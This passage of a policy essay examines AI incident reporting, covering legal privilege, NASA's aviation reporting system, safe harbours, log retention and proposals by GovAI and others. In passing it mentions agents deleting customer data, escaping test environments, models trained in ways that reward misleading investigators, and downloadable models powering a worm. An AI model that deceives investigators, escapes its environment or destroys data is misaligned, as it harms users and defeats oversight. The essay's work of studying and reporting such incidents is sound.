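Governments also have difficulty collecting records of harm. Companies generally accept that security information will be collected, because it helps them protect their own systems, but they have reason to resist a record of harm. McGregor gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to collect and distribute data on dangerous products is still contested.

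Some evidence supports his explanation. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports, though this shows only what they expected to do. Wei and Heim also point to competition, since AI developers have been reluctant to share technical details even when no one has been harmed. OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their agents' misbehaviour in 2026, so the fear of lawsuits doesn't prevent all disclosure.

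### Sending incidents through company lawyers

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements. In the hospital case, the software company's engineers might receive an instruction to query any unusually high dose, but no document describing the patient's injury. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's legal team already works with its engineering and safety teams when the company responds to incidents.

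Experience with cyberattacks suggests that it could be hard to hold anyone to account. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, and found that attacked companies routinely put lawyers in charge of the response. One reason is legal privilege, which can keep an investigator's findings out of court if the investigator is helping a lawyer give legal advice.

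None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. Lawyers also often stopped investigators from recommending better defences, and limited which employees could read the findings. The companies may have learned less from the attacks as a result.

The study by Schwarcz and colleagues is a limited test of McGregor's proposal, because interviews can't establish how common a practice is and the study left out in-house general counsel. McGregor wants in-house lawyers to pass lessons to engineers, but many of the outside lawyers did the opposite. In-house lawyers also have to protect the company in court, so they would need clear instructions to put safety lessons first.

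The legal protection may be weak as well. After a breach in 2015, the health insurer Premera Blue Cross tried to keep two earlier technology audits out of court. The judge refused because the audits were a normal part of Premera's business, even though lawyers had supervised them. A judge could take the same view of a routine review of AI incidents. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, reports that challenges to the secrecy of investigators' reports have increased as more people sue over data breaches.

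### Starting with security

McGregor advises governments to collect reports of AI security incidents first and broaden the system later. There is good evidence that companies find security information easier to share. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that the sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements, but doesn't describe them.

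Compulsory security reports can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite research on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. These laws reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

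However, a security database would omit many of the harms in AIID. It would not include the note-taking software's wrong dose, or hiring software's rejection of qualified applicants, because nobody attacked either system. McGregor presents security as a starting point, but nothing would oblige a government to cover other harms.

Critics can fairly object that both of his remedies keep information from the public. They may prevent the next wrong dose, but the patient wouldn't learn what happened to her. Schwarcz and colleagues propose a better compromise for cyberattacks. The law would protect material a company produces while responding to an attack, whether or not lawyers were involved, but the company would have to disclose specific evidence and analysis.

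In the hospital case, this could mean disclosing the software version, the consultation log and the date the company learned of the error. Its engineers' frank emails about the causes would stay confidential. Some lawsuits would be harder to win without those emails, but the patient would have facts she probably can't get now.

### How protected reporting works in aviation

McGregor wants the AI field to adopt the "blameless" culture that he credits for aviation's success, in which people report failures because they expect others to learn from the reports rather than punish them. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975, though its rules are stricter than "blameless" suggests.

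The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates American aviation, but pilots, mechanics and others send their safety reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and returns it as a receipt, without keeping a copy. NASA also removes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA can't use the report to punish anyone.

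The FAA can still investigate if it learns of the violation in another way, such as from radar data. It may then formally find that a pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
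- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days.

These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to report them through this system and forwards any such reports to the authorities with names attached.

A system like aviation's would suit an engineer who gave an AI agent too much access and caught the mistake before anything happened, but it would not protect a company whose agent had already deleted a customer's data. Many events in AIID involved actual harm, so aviation's rules are a poor argument for protecting companies from the consequences of those events.

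The model may also be hard to copy. American railways set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. They doubt AI developers would be more willing to join, because they compete fiercely and have almost no unions to help run a reporting programme, as unions do for some of the FAA's other programmes.

Protection for whole companies is riskier than protection for individuals. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told an FAA inspector that it had missed compulsory checks for cracks in some planes. The inspector encouraged the airline to use a separate programme that lets companies avoid penalties by disclosing their own violations. But he didn't order it to ground the planes, which made 1,451 flights over the next nine days, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers, according to OIG, the Transportation Department's inspector general.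 A protected report should never let a company keep using a product it knows may be unsafe.

### Proposed repairs

Three sets of proposals address different faults in AI incident reporting. GovAI made seven recommendations in September 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes a national system for the United States that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, responds to New York's new law on advanced AI.

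| Fault | Proposed repair | Main cost or objection |
|---|---|---|
| Companies don't have to report most events that nearly caused harm | Compulsory reports of near misses, and of incidents during training, testing and internal use (GovAI) | Too many reports |
| Outsiders can't establish the cause | Independent investigation of serious cases (GovAI; Dixon and Frase) | Scarce experts, and no power to order repairs |
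| Evidence disappears | Rules on which data to keep (GovAI); automatic recorders (Dixon and Frase) | Privacy and trade secrets |
| Nobody can tell whose agent acted | More reliable ways to trace agents (GovAI) | Harder for models that anyone can download |
| Companies fear the consequences of being candid | Trials of legal protection for early reports (GovAI) | Immunity for wrongdoers |
| The rules miss many events and organisations | Three kinds of reporting (Dixon and Frase); duties beyond the largest developers (Matias and Zhang) | More work for small organisations |
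| Reports don't lead to repairs | Compulsory repair plans, with checks that companies carry them out (GovAI) | Regulators need enough staff to check |

### Near misses and overload

A system that collects only harmful events misses most of the events people could learn from. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents caused no harm. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that near misses can be useful but wants companies to share them voluntarily, because broad legal duties could produce so many reports that serious ones are overlooked. The Forum's members have an interest in avoiding such duties, since they would have to file the reports, but the risk of overload is real.

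A collision near Washington shows what can happen when an agency has plenty of data but doesn't analyse it properly. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Records already existed of 15,214 earlier events in which aircraft had come close to each other, 85 of them serious. Gizmodo's *FAA Could Have Prevented Fatal D.C. Plane Collision, Investigation Finds* reports that such events had been reviewed only case by case.

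The FAA had also received direct warnings. After a near miss at the same place in 2013, a working group recommended removing or relocating the helicopter route, but the agency did neither, according to Claims Journal's *‘Systemic’ Flaws Led to Fatal Midair Crash Near Washington* (2026). More reports would probably not have prevented the crash, because the existing ones already showed the danger.

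For AI, lawmakers could limit the duty to report to a few clearly defined events, such as an agent escaping its test environment, and leave other near misses to voluntary reports. They would also have to pay for people to look for patterns in the reports.

### Independent investigators

The NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash, named the FAA's failures as part of the probable cause of the Washington collision. An agency is less likely to find itself at fault, which is the best argument for the proposals from GovAI and from Dixon and Frase. AI investigators would need to be just as independent of developers and of any regulator that had approved or ignored the system.

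But the NTSB can only make recommendations. It issued 50 after the collision, and six months later its chairwoman was still pressing for action on the open ones (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). An AI investigation board would therefore need a regulator that could order repairs, as NHTSA can press for a recall.

Matias and Zhang warn that some training methods can reward AI models for misleading the people who test or investigate them, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators therefore need records of what a model did, as well as the model's own explanation.

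### Logs and privacy

Companies may not keep these records for long. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The false murder tip in Philadelphia went unnoticed for about two months, so if a customer's agent had sent it, Anthropic might have deleted the log before anyone knew to look for it.

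Keeping all logs for years would create other dangers. The note-taking software's logs contain private conversations between doctors and patients, which thieves could steal or courts could demand. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for a limited period, extending that period when someone reports a problem, and setting a longer one from the start for riskier uses. Ordinary reports would contain only redacted logs.

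Dixon and Frase suggest equipping AI systems with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would save technical data about the system and its surroundings during an incident. They acknowledge that companies may object to revealing proprietary data. Letting only investigators see the data would reduce this problem, but the public would then have to trust their summary. Publishing the product, version, cause and repair seems a reasonable minimum.

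### Protection without immunity

GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, rules that protect companies from some penalties if they report early and candidly. But a careless company could report a failure just to escape punishment. Aviation's limits on similar protection would help, because they exclude deliberate violations, accidents and people with a recent record of breaking the rules.

A safe harbour for AI should also require the company to stop the danger promptly, which the Southwest case shows is essential. It should protect the company only from regulators' penalties, so that people who were harmed could still seek compensation. Companies would still have some of the fear of lawsuits that McGregor describes, but removing it entirely would mean stopping victims from seeking compensation so that others could learn from the incident.

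### Reporting beyond the largest developers

New York's law applies to developers of models that take enormous computing power to train. Matias and Zhang argue that computing power is a poor guide to the danger from agents, which also depends on how independently they act, where people use them and what tools they have. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. A developer usually can't see what people do with a model after they download it, and so can't report the incidents that result.

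Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole chain, including the companies that build products and the organisations that use them. A European survey supports this. Of the consumers who reported a product problem, 81% told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. A patient would probably complain about the note-taking software to the hospital, and the model's developer might never hear of it.

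Under Dixon and Frase's proposal, companies would have to report certain serious events, professionals could voluntarily report others, and members of the public could report harm that organisations had missed or concealed. All three kinds of report would follow a common minimum standard so that analysts could combine them. Someone would still have to check the public's reports, remove duplicates and separate safety problems from ordinary complaints.

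The burden that reporting places on small organisations is a serious objection. In the US, 22 federal agencies already impose at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. One model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of everything from pollution to railway accidents and forwards each one to the right agency. With a similar office for AI, a hospital could report a wrong dose once, without first working out whether the fault lay in the model, the software or the hospital's own settings.
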